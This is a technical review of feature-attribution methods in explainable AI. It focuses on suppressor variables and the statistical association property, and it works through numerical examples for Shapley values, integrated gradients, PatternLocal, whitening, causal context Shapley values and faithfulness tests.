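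In their hiring example, a regulator finds that a model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a relation between sex and job performance in the training data. Alternatively, sex may be unrelated to performance but affect another feature, and the model may be subtracting that effect so that its output no longer varies with sex. A method that credits suppressors gives sex a non-zero score in both cases, although the regulator would probably object only to the first.

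The same discussion includes a developer who wants to delete unused inputs and so needs a list of every feature the model uses. If the list left out suppressors, the developer would delete them and make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can meet the needs of the regulator, the developer and a doctor worried about confounding. They defend the dependence condition for purposes like the regulator's and the doctor's, so the developer is not a counterexample to their position.

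### Two sets of features

The 2022 proposal distinguishes two sets. One contains the features that influence the model's decisions. For a linear model, these are the features with non-zero weights, but Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues did not attempt a precise definition for more complex models. The other set contains the features that depend on the target. Feature Xj belongs to it if, for some value x of the feature and some value y of the target,

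P(Xj = x, Y = y) ≠ P(Xj = x) × P(Y = y).

This second set depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model. In the Gaussian example, the first set is {X1, X2} and the second is {X1}.

The inequality restates the marginal definition of relevance that John and colleagues rejected in 1994. Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues use it only as a minimum requirement that every feature a method marks as important must belong to the second set. Haufe and colleagues now call this requirement the SAP. Even this minimum requires a method to give both inputs of the XOR target a score of zero.

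The two sets give four kinds of feature.

| Influences the model | Depends on the target | Example | Non-zero score under the SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blood pressure, when it is related to the disease | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Age, when it only corrects the blood pressure | Forbidden |
| No | Yes | A copy of a useful feature that the model ignores | Allowed |
| No | No | A random number that the model ignores | Forbidden |

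The third row shows why the SAP is not sufficient for a good explanation. A method could give the ignored copy the highest score and still satisfy the property, although that score would describe the model poorly. A list of each feature's correlation with the target satisfies it without using the model. So does a method that gives every feature a score of zero, because the SAP never requires a non-zero score. The SAP also doesn't restrict the size or sign of the scores it allows.

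The property also does not exclude confounders. In the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues, the confounded watermark is associated with the class, so a method may give it a high score. This is useful to someone looking for confounders, but they cannot tell from the score alone whether the feature is a confounder or a genuine sign of the class. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the features found by a method that satisfies the SAP as sensible starting points.

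### Do people read importance as association?

The case for the SAP depends on a claim about how readers interpret scores. In 2022, Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues supported this claim with examples from papers that introduced attribution methods, such as the flu diagnosis, and not with an experiment. Evidence from other researchers partly supports the claim.

The most direct evidence comes from published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them mistakenly treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, so misreading is common even among researchers. One paper took SHAP values as indicators of which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to identify what makes hotel guests satisfied.

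*Prediction of recovery from multiple organ dysfunction syndrome in pediatric sepsis patients* uses SHAP values to find the features most relevant to a model's predictions and "thereby determine risk factors", an inference that a suppressor would invalidate. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on predicting live births after fertility treatment, is more careful. It warns that a high SHAP value is not evidence of a causal effect, but still describes the values as measures of "statistical association within the model". That description is also wrong for a pure suppressor, because the optimal model's output in the Gaussian example is independent of X2.

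By contrast, the researchers in a third medical paper, *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, which concerns patients with fragility fractures, correctly warn that high importance does not imply a significant correlation. They had found no significant correlation between any single feature and the length of stay, and their models differed greatly in which features they ranked as important. However, they also concluded that it would be inappropriate to base clinical decisions on importance alone when the usual correlations are missing.

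User studies suggest that people often infer more than association from importance scores. *EUCA* (2021) tested several forms of explanation on people without technical training, and some participants assumed that the scores were causal. One said that the scores show the main factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". Some participants also assumed that the features were independent of one another, which would rule out suppression.

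*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which people used explanations of decisions about applicants. The participants often understood how the features ranked and how each had affected the prediction. But four of them also took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way an applicant should change that feature. The scores did not contain that information, and the participants relied on their own assumptions instead.

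This evidence supports the claim that people read attributions as facts about the world, but it does not establish that they infer marginal dependence. Wang and colleagues, for example, judged the direction of an explanation by how the outcome would change if a feature changed, which is closer to a causal effect. None of these studies was designed to test what people conclude from a score given to a known suppressor.

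If methods had to guarantee whatever readers infer, requiring association would be too weak, because many readers infer causation. The SAP does not make the inference from *EUCA* valid, because targeting a confounded feature would still fail. A defender can answer that the SAP removes one source of error and is not meant to remove them all. Features that affect the target are normally associated with it, unless their effects cancel exactly, so readers looking for causes lose little when a method excludes suppressors.

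Another response to misreading is to keep the methods and change how people use them. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by more rigorous means. Under that rule, a suppressor's score takes up some of a researcher's time but does not lead to a false conclusion. The rule is less helpful to a doctor who must decide about one patient and cannot run a further study.

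Wang and colleagues also tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data where they knew the true relationships. The explanations were often reasonable on average but sometimes badly wrong, even for accurate models. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the errors. Correlated features are not always suppressors, but the result suggests that a warning to train a better model would not be enough.

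Haufe and colleagues add that misreadings may reinforce themselves. A suppressor's role is stable, so a method may highlight it repeatedly and lead readers to believe that it carries indispensable information about the target. A defender of the necessity view could reply that this belief is partly right, because the best prediction requires the suppressor even though the suppressor alone carries no information about the target.

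### A benchmark of linear images

Defining the correct features from the data let researchers build datasets with known answers. Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues generated 8-by-8-pixel images by adding three components: a signal pattern multiplied by the class label of −1 or +1, a distractor pattern multiplied by a random number, and background noise correlated between pixels. The signal and distractor patterns partly overlapped.

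Pixels in the overlap contain both the signal and the distractor. A pixel with only the distractor is independent of the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the overlap, so it is a suppressor. Pixels outside both patterns can also be suppressors, because their background noise may help predict some of the noise in the signal pixels.

The researchers created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several noise levels and trained linear classifiers on them. The best possible classifier for these data is linear, so the models had the right form for the task. The researchers defined the correct answer for an attribution method as the set of pixels in the signal pattern.

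The researchers scored the methods by AUROC and precision. AUROC here is the chance that a random signal pixel gets a higher importance score than a random pixel outside the signal. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the signal.

When the signal was strong, methods that use patterns instead of weights came close to a perfect score. LIME and permutation importance stayed near an AUROC of 0.6, only slightly better than a random ordering of the pixels. Most of the other methods also failed to separate the signal pixels from suppressors.

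The success of the pattern methods is unsurprising, because the weights-to-patterns conversion estimates the covariance between each pixel and the class, which in these data is proportional to the pixel's value in the signal pattern. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to the correct answer. The best classifier's weights also converge with more data, but to values that are nonzero for the suppressors.

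The low scores of LIME and permutation importance show that these methods do not find the features associated with the target, but not that they misdescribe the classifiers, which did give weight to pixels outside the signal. If the researchers had defined the correct answer as every pixel with a non-zero weight, highlighting a suppressor would have counted as a success. The benchmark therefore measures how closely each method follows the dependence view and cannot be evidence for that view.

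### The Gaussian example, method by method

A benchmark cannot show whether a method failed in principle or because of noisy data and poor settings. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues therefore analysed a range of methods mathematically on the Gaussian example, assuming the Bayes-optimal classifier with weights of 0.703 and −0.711. Most methods gave the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise terms were correlated.

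The table gives the scores of four methods.

| Method | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 0.905 | 0 |

The paper's printed formulas for the pattern, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations differ from the results of direct calculation, but both lead to the same conclusion about whether each method assigns importance to the suppressor.

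For a linear model, the gradient for each feature is its weight. LIME gives the same result in its basic form, because the best linear approximation to a linear model is the model itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition also reduce to the weights in this case.

These methods cannot detect suppression because it cannot be determined from the model's function alone. Suppose a second dataset has class means (0.703, −0.711) and (−0.703, 0.711) and independent noise terms with variance 1. The optimal weights are again 0.703 and −0.711, but X2 alone now predicts the class correctly 76% of the time, and its weight adds evidence instead of removing noise. A method that receives only the model and the case to explain must give the same scores for both datasets. It can satisfy the SAP on the first only if it also gives X2 a score of zero on the second, where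 X2 is informative and the model uses it.

**Integrated gradients** compares a case with a baseline, often an input of all zeros, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so each score is the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. For the earlier case with X1 = 0.5 and X2 = −0.6, the scores are 0.351 for X1 and 0.427 for X2, the same as the interventional Shapley scores.

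The suppressor's score follows from an axiom called sensitivity, which the method's designers proposed in 2017. Under this axiom, if a case and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. A case with X1 = 0 and X2 = −0.6 differs from the zero baseline only in X2, and the output rises from 0 to 0.427. Sensitivity therefore requires a non-zero score for X2, but the SAP requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms meaningful sanity checks but deny that they define a correct explanation.

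**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would change the decision. The shortest path from a case to the boundary of a linear classifier runs in the direction of the weights. In the same case, the output is 0.778 and the weights have unit length, so the nearest point on the boundary is

X1: 0.5 − 0.778 × 0.703 = −0.047

X2: −0.6 + 0.778 × 0.711 = −0.046.

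Following the explanation would thus mean lowering X1 by 0.547 and raising X2 by 0.554. The larger change is to X2, the suppressor, although changing it would not affect Y. Haufe and colleagues also question whether anyone could make this change, because the two features share a source of noise and it may be impossible to change X2 in reality without also changing that noise in X1.

**Permutation importance and pixel flipping** both change one feature's values and measure how much the model's error increases. Permutation importance shuffles the values among the cases, while pixel flipping, in this example, replaces them all with zero, which is their mean. The scores in the table use the average squared difference between the model's output and Y as the error.

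| Input to the classifier | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Both features intact | 0.231 |
| X1 shuffled | 2.142 |
| X2 shuffled | 0.736 |
| X1 set to zero | 1.253 |
| X2 set to zero | 0.484 |

Subtracting 0.231 from the other rows gives the scores. If s1 is the standard deviation of the noise in X1, the score of X2 under pixel flipping is

w1² × c² × s1² = 0.494 × 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.253,

and under permutation importance it is exactly twice that. Setting X2 to zero leaves the model with noise that it would otherwise have cancelled. Shuffling X2 does the same, but the model also subtracts values from unrelated cases and so adds an equal amount of new noise.

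Both scores are positive unless c is zero, in which case the noise terms are uncorrelated and X2 is not a suppressor. The exact scores depend on scaling the weights to unit length, because squared error changes with the size of the output, but no other non-zero scale would reduce the suppressor's score to zero.

**Patterns and average outputs.** The pattern in the table is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, without the division by the output's variance in the original brain-imaging formula. It comes from multiplying the data covariance matrix by the weights:

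X1: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.905

X2: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0.

The 2023 formula omits the signal from the variance of X1, which would give X1 a value of 0.202. Clark and colleagues include the signal in their later paper on whitening. The suppressor's value is zero with either matrix, because its variance contains no signal.

The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) also gives X2 zero. It calculates the model's average output among cases that share a value of the feature and measures how much that average varies across values. Since the output is independent of X2, the average is the same for every value of X2. A partial dependence plot also averages the output at each value of X2, but it does so by setting X2 to that value in all cases and leaving X1 unchanged. The average output then falls by 0.711 for each unit increase in X2, so the suppressor appears influential.

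Wilming and colleagues showed that both Shapley rules credit the suppressor, X2. They also derived a negative share of the explained variance for X2, which is possible only because their calculation keeps the full model's weights when it leaves features out. If an analyst refits the weights for each set of features, adding a feature can never reduce the explained variance. The share of X2 is then 0.110, the same as under the Shapley average in regression.

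The methods that do not count the suppressor, X2, as important all measure how the output varies with a feature across real cases, where X1 and X2 keep their usual relation. Permutation importance and conditional Shapley values also use the data, but they still assign importance to X2.

### Suppressors with a little signal

All these results concern a pure suppressor, whose importance is unambiguously zero under the dependence view. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true importance score for a suppressor that also carries a little information about the target.

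The difficulty appears when X2 in the Gaussian example becomes a × Y + E2, where a is the strength of the signal in X2. The noise stays the same, and the weights again have unit length.

| Signal a in X2 | Accuracy with X2 alone | Accuracy with both | Accuracy lost without X2 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 96.9% | 10.1 points | −0.711 |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 points | −0.688 |
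| 0.3 | 66.4% | 91.4% | 4.6 points | −0.607 |
| 0.632 | 81.4% | 86.8% | 0 | 0 |

As X2 becomes a better predictor by itself, it becomes less useful alongside X1. When the model subtracts X2 to remove noise, it also subtracts some of the signal. In the last row, the two effects cancel out and the best classifier does not use X2, although a classifier that uses only X2 is right 81.4% of the time.

In the second row, X2 still works mainly as a suppressor. Its weight has hardly changed and remains negative, although X2 is now positively associated with Y. The SAP allowed only a score of zero in the first row, but here it allows any score, including the full −0.688. A score based on association would be small and positive, one based on lost accuracy would be fairly large, and the SAP gives no reason to prefer either.

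With real data, an analyst may not know whether a feature belongs in the first row or the second. The correlation between X2 and Y in the second row is 0.14, and a standard significance test at the 5% level needs about 400 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

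## 2023 to 2026: interactions, non-linear models and causal corrections

The dependence view works poorly for features that matter only in combination. In the XOR example with the lamp, the SAP requires a score of zero for both wall switches, although together they determine whether the lamp is on. Defenders of the view can call age unrelated to a disease when it only corrects the blood pressure, but they cannot call the switches unrelated to the lamp.

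Martin and Haufe accept this objection, although Haufe helped to develop the dependence view. They write that interactions can create information that no single feature has, so measuring each feature's importance separately is not enough. Their printed example, the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, is wrong because the product depends on each variable. It equals 1 a quarter of the time overall, but half of the time when the first variable is 1. A correct example is the XOR of the two variables, which is independent of each one alone.

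One way to defend the dependence view is to test groups of features for association with the target. A feature could count as important if it belongs to a minimal group, which is a group associated with the target that contains no smaller group associated with the target. The two switches form a minimal group, so both count as important. In the discrete suppressor example, X1 is associated with Y by itself, so X1 and X2 do not form a minimal group and X2 still counts as unimportant.

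This rule misses some other interactions. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene, and half of carriers and half of non-carriers receive a drug. Carriers always recover with the drug and never without it, while half of non-carriers recover either way. The recovery rate is 75% with the drug and 25% without it, so the drug is a minimal group by itself. The gene on its own has no association with recovery and belongs to no minimal group, although it determines whether the drug works.

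The rule also counts the encryption key as important, because it uses only probabilities and so cannot tell the key from a switch.

### Correct answers in the XAI-TRIS benchmark

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested attribution methods on non-linear problems. For each problem, they generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels by placing tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, over noisy backgrounds. They then trained classifiers on four tasks.

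| Task | Difference between the classes | What one pixel in a shape reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner | The class changes its average |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they change the strength of the noise | The class changes its variance, not its average |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in any position and orientation | Almost nothing, away from the edges |
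| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | Nothing |

The correct answer in every task is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. Clark and colleagues state that, when the shapes have fixed positions, these are the same pixels that depend on the class. That is false for the XOR task. A pixel in the T is brighter than the background in two of the four sign combinations, one from each class. The four combinations are equally frequent, so the pixel's brightness has the same distribution in both classes. The same is true of pixels in the L, so no pixel would be important under the one-feature rule.

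Their general requirement is looser than that rule because it also allows features associated with the target "by construction", which covers the XOR pixels. The minimal-group rule gives their answer more precisely. In the XOR task, any pixel from the T forms a minimal group with any pixel from the L, and no background pixel belongs to a minimal group.

The benchmark creates suppressors by smoothing the background noise. Neighbouring pixels then have similar noise, so a pixel just outside a shape helps a classifier estimate the noise inside it. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. The suppressors in the benchmark make prediction much more accurate. A linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time on unsmoothed noise with a signal weight of 0.03. On smoothed noise, it was right 100% of the time, even though the signal weight was only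 0.02.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model. Most methods placed importance less accurately when the background noise was smooth, as one would expect if they credited suppressors. With smooth noise, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all of them in the XOR and moving-shape tasks. The filter uses neither the model nor the class labels, so a good score on these images does not prove that a method explains a model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best in the XOR task but did worse when the shapes moved.

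### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the conversion from weights to patterns to single predictions of any model. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Approximate the model near the case with a linear model, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient.
2. Apply this linear model to real training cases, giving more weight to those near the case.
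3. Calculate how strongly each feature varies with the linear model's output across the weighted cases.

If x is the features and s the linear model's output, the scores are

a = Cov(x, s) / (Var(s) + λ),

where λ is a small number that stabilises the estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output instead of the true target because they want to explain the model. Using the target would explain only the task.

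They illustrate the method with an XOR problem that includes a suppressor. Two independent signals, s1 and s2, have standard normal distributions. Y is +1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. A noise source d affects three features:

X1 = s1 + d

X2 = s2 − d

X3 = d.

The best classifier takes the sign of (X1 − X3) × (X2 + X3), which equals s1 × s2. For a case with s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the weights of the local linear model are proportional to −1 for X1, 2 for X2 and 3 for X3, so the suppressor, X3, gets the largest weight. If d has variance 1, the features' covariances with the linear model's output are −1, 2 and 0, so the conversion removes the suppressor and keeps both features that carry the signals.

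Each of the three features alone is independent of Y. PatternLocal therefore violates the SAP here by giving X1 and X2 non-zero scores, and these scores allow it to handle the interaction.

Gjølbye and colleagues calculate with covariances from the whole dataset, but the method itself gives nearby cases more weight. The table shows what happens to the suppressor in the same case when the weights follow a bell curve centered on that case.

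| Standard deviation of the bell curve | Size of X3's score relative to X2's |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| No conversion | 1.5 |

In a small neighbourhood the features vary almost independently, so their covariances no longer show that the model cancels X3. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor better but describes the data around the case less well.

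On XAI-TRIS, Gjølbye and colleagues explained networks that were at least 90% accurate. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it when shapes moved over smooth backgrounds. In another XOR test, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

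The comparison favoured PatternLocal in one respect, because it had more settings to tune than LIME and several other methods had none. The researchers tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to match the known correct pixels, which someone working with real data would not have.

The results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The distances in the table measure how far the importance assigned by a method lies from the lesions, so lower is better. The last two columns include only regions with a score above 0.9.

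| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Importance outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal is best only in the middle column, and even its top regions lie mostly outside the lesions. Integrated gradients varied greatly from image to image. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

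Gjølbye and colleagues also applied PatternLocal to electroencephalography (EEG) data, which record electrical activity at the scalp, from people imagining movements, and they report physiologically plausible explanations. An online summary of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports how well a simple electrical source in the brain could reproduce each map, with scores of 0.756 for PatternLocal, 0.604 for LIME and 0.738 for the unprocessed recordings. If these figures are right, PatternLocal's maps are much more plausible than LIME's but hardly more plausible than the raw data.

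### PatternGAM

Suppressors also affect models that people consider easy to interpret. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, and an analyst can plot each curve to see what the feature contributes. In the Gaussian example, the curve for X2 is a straight line, and the log odds of Y = +1 fall by 7.0 for each unit increase in X2. A reader could easily mistake this slope for an association between X2 and Y.

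Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, address this with PatternGAM, which generalises patterns from linear models to GAMs. Martin and Haufe summarise PatternGAM, PatternLocal and the original conversion as ways of fitting each feature to the target by itself. Such a fit would give a flat line for X2, but also for each input of an XOR problem. The summary is less accurate for PatternLocal, which assigns importance to features that are individually unassociated with the target.

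### Removing correlations before training

Suppression depends on correlated features, so removing correlations before training might prevent the problem. Whitening does this by replacing the features with new ones that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Clark and colleagues compared five techniques of this kind. One of them, partial regression, replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict, although the resulting features may still be correlated.

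They derived the optimal weights for the two-feature Gaussian model and found that only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. The table shows four of the techniques applied to the Gaussian example with a noise correlation of 0.8.

| Preprocessing | Size of the second weight relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Scaling to variance 1 only | 0.53 |
| Cholesky whitening | 0.63 |
| Sphering | 0.39 |
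| Optimal signal preservation | 0.29 |
| Partial regression | 0 |

Sphering changes all features together using their covariances, and optimal signal preservation does so using their correlations. Cholesky whitening goes through the features in order and removes from each one what the earlier ones predict, so its result depends on the order. With X2 first, it too would give the suppressor a weight of zero.

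These weights belong to the new features. Partial regression replaces X1 with X1 − 1.012 × X2, which is already the best classifier's output, so X2 is no longer needed as a separate input. Sphering mixes some of X1 into the second feature, which then has a correlation of −0.32 with Y. Giving this new feature a non-zero weight does not violate the SAP, but it is a mistake to read that weight as X2's.

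On small XAI-TRIS images, sphering, optimal signal preservation and the closely related symmetric orthogonalization helped most. They brought attribution scores almost back to the level seen with independent noise, although the benefit varied between attribution methods and models. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening helped least.

Clark and colleagues say that partial regression works with two features but not with more. For an optimal linear classifier, however, it works with any number, because the weight on each new feature is proportional to the difference between the original feature's class averages, which is zero for a pure suppressor. A more likely reason for the poor results is that neighbouring pixels in smooth noise predict each other almost perfectly, so the regression leaves very little of each pixel, and that remainder is hard to estimate. Three of the four tasks are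 also non-linear.

Whitening requires training a new model on the transformed data. It therefore cannot correct the explanation of a model that is already in use.

### Causal context Shapley values

Martin and Haufe argue that data and a model are not enough to identify suppression, because it depends on what causes what. Their causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, add a causal graph. An ordinary Shapley calculation asks how much a feature changes the expected target when someone has observed certain other features. With cc-Shapley, someone has set those other features from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If S is the set of other features and do(S) means setting them, feature Xj adds

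E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The method averages this amount over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights.

The interventional rule in SHAP also sets features, but only as inputs to a model. cc-Shapley intervenes on the real quantities and measures the change in the expected target instead of the change in a model's output.

Observing a collider creates an association between its causes, but setting its value does not. In the diabetes example, both diabetes and breakfast raise blood glucose. If a doctor could fix a patient's glucose at 150 with an infusion, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so learning what the patient had eaten would leave the chance of diabetes at 15%.

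For an observed reading, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 105) − 1.73.

At a glucose reading of 150, the log odds of diabetes are 6.67 (a 99.9% chance) after 60 g of carbohydrates and −1.33 (a 21% chance) after 110 g. If the doctor does not know what the patient ate, the chance is 92%.

For the patient who ate 110 g, learning the glucose level first raises the chance of diabetes from 15% to 92%, and learning about the breakfast then lowers it to 21%. Learning about the breakfast first leaves the chance at 15%, and learning the glucose level then raises it to 21%. Averaging each variable's contribution over the two orders gives the ordinary Shapley values in the table.

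| | After 60 g | After 110 g |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of diabetes | 99.9% | 21% |
| Ordinary Shapley value, glucose | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary Shapley value, carbohydrates | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| cc-Shapley value, glucose | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| cc-Shapley value, carbohydrates | 0 | 0 |

Glucose has the same score under both methods because nothing in this example influences breakfast, so setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it. Carbohydrates score zero under cc-Shapley because they add nothing when someone has set the glucose level.

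On the dependence view, zero is the right score because carbohydrates are unrelated to diabetes in this model. Martin and Haufe add that cc-Shapley still uses the information about breakfast but counts it towards glucose. The score for glucose is 0.81 after a normal breakfast and 0.42 after a large one.

On the necessity view, zero is wrong because the diagnosis depends on breakfast. A doctor who did not ask about it would put the second patient's chance of diabetes at 92% instead of 21%. The cc-Shapley values also no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the second patient, the ordinary values add up to 0.06, the rise from 15% to 21%, while the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.42, so someone who saw only the latter would not learn that anything counted against diabetes.

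The method also applies to suppressors that are themselves informative. In a second simulated example, the patient has not eaten, and the features are glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but it also raises both blood measurements, so it is another possible explanation for high readings. Ordinary Shapley values are negative for high BMI, as if it lowered the risk. The cc-Shapley value of BMI equals the information that BMI alone provides about diabetes, so it is positive for high BMI.

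### Interactions with a causal graph

A causal graph can separate the lamp from the encrypted message, which probabilities alone cannot do. Suppose the target is 1 in both cases.

| Example | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, with two switches | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Secret bit, with an encrypted bit (X1) and a key (X2) | 0.25 | 0 |

Each switch gets credit because its position shows whether the lamp is on once someone has set the other switch. The key gets no credit because the encrypted bit no longer depends on the secret when someone sets that bit by hand.

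The switches and the encrypted bit get non-zero scores although each is independent of the target, so cc-Shapley does not satisfy the SAP here. Martin and Haufe's proof that it satisfies the SAP assumes faithfulness, which XOR violates. In general, cc-Shapley guarantees a score of zero only to features that have no path to the target or whose every path to it contains a collider. This criterion is a causal version of the dependence view, and it avoids the interaction objection because it does not require an important feature to be associated with the target on its own.

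Other methods that combine Shapley values with causal information answer different questions. According to Martin and Haufe, do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, also sets the feature under study. In this model, changing a patient's glucose or breakfast would not change whether the patient has diabetes, so both features get zero. That result is sensible for someone trying to prevent the disease, but it does not help with diagnosis.

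Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues in 2020, explain the model's output and still give carbohydrates a negative score. Martin and Haufe also adapted asymmetric Shapley values, a method by Frye and colleagues, to use the target instead of the model. The adapted version works in the diabetes example but behaves inconsistently when one variable acts through another.

### Obtaining the graph

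cc-Shapley is hard to use in practice mainly because its scores depend on a causal graph that analysts often do not have. An analyst who mistook the key for a switch would give it a score of 0.25 and would not be able to detect the mistake from the data.

Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 eight-feature linear systems to test whether an algorithm could find the causal graph. They measured how much one feature's coefficient changed when they accounted for a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting its value left the coefficient almost the same. The algorithm worked from the data alone, but it requires linear relations and non-normal noise.

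They also used real measurements of eight proteins, for which a causal graph already existed, to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Considered alone, another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The theory predicts this pattern if colliders caused the reversal, but the true importance of PKC is unknown, so the result cannot show which score is right.

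The method assumes that no unobserved variable influences several of the observed ones, so in the Gaussian example an analyst would have to include the common source of noise in the graph. The calculation also requires two fitted models for each feature and each set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with every added feature. The method is also difficult to apply to images, because a causal graph requires variables with a fixed meaning. In the moving-shape task, the same pixel can be part of a T in one image and background in the next.

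## 2024 to 2026: judging an explanation under each view

cc-Shapley judges a feature by its causal role in the world, but many people want an explanation to tell them which features a model uses. For a suppressor, it is not obvious what "use" means. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which

X1 = Y − X2

and X2 is independent of the target Y. The best model adds the two features, because X1 + X2 = Y. It gives both a weight of 1, yet its output always equals Y and is therefore statistically independent of X2.

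### Two ways to change a feature

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into a model, so "changing X2" can mean changing either the real feature or the number entered. Suppose Y and X2 can each be −1 or +1, and both are +1 in a particular case.

| | X1 | X2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| X2 changes in the world | 2 | −1 | +1 |
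| Only the number entered for X2 changes | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If X2 changes in the world, X1 changes with it and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the X2 value in the model's input, X1 keeps its old value and the output flips. The new output is correct, because a real case with X1 = 0 and X2 = −1 has a target of −1.

The necessity view relies on changes that separate X2 from X1. For example, if X2 is withheld, the model can no longer cancel the noise in X1. The dependence view relies on comparisons in which X1 and X2 keep their usual relation, as they do across real cases and when X2 changes in the world. The model uses X2 only in the sense that its output responds to the number entered for X2, since the output does not vary with X2 in reality.

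A physical change does not always match the second row of the table. In the Gaussian example, a hidden source of noise may affect both features, and each may also have noise of its own. If the source accounts for all of the correlation and affects both features in proportion to their noise, raising it by one standard deviation raises X1 by 0.8 and X2 by 0.632. The best output, X1 − 1.012 × X2, then rises by 0.16 while Y stays the same. Haufe and colleagues note that such interventions can affect the output, though not in ways that correlate with changes in Y. But if an engineer recalibrates only the sensor that records X2, X1 stays the same and the output changes by 1.012 for every unit change in X2, just as it would if someone typed in a different value. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify what else stays fixed.

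### Faithfulness tests and the SAP

Faithfulness tests, such as the patch-removal test that Kindermans and colleagues used, are central to how researchers evaluate explanations. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics and called fidelity, another name for faithfulness, the "foundation of the entire evaluation process".

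Explanation A of the optimal classifier in the Gaussian example gives the typical size of each feature's interventional Shapley score, and explanation B gives the pattern. Shuffling X1 lowers the classifier's accuracy from 96.9% to 50%, and shuffling X2 lowers it to 80.9%. An explanation passes a simple faithfulness test if it gives a non-zero score to every feature whose shuffling lowers accuracy and a score of zero to the others.

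| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of X1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Score of X2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Faithfulness test | Passes | Fails |
| SAP | Fails | Passes |

Other versions of the test also count against explanation B. If the tester retrains the classifier without X2, accuracy still falls to 86.8%. If the tester instead replaces X2 with values that are realistic given X1, accuracy cannot exceed 86.8%, because the classifier has no information beyond X1.

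Some faithfulness tests use only the ranking of the features, and these do not favor crediting suppressors in the same way. Both explanations rank X1 first, so they score the same on a test that deletes the highest-ranked feature first. The raw weights rank X2 first, at 0.711 against 0.703 for X1. Deleting X2 lowers accuracy only to 86.8%, whereas deleting X1 lowers it to 50%, so the pattern scores better than the weights on this test. Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests favor methods that credit suppressors, but this depends on the version of the test.

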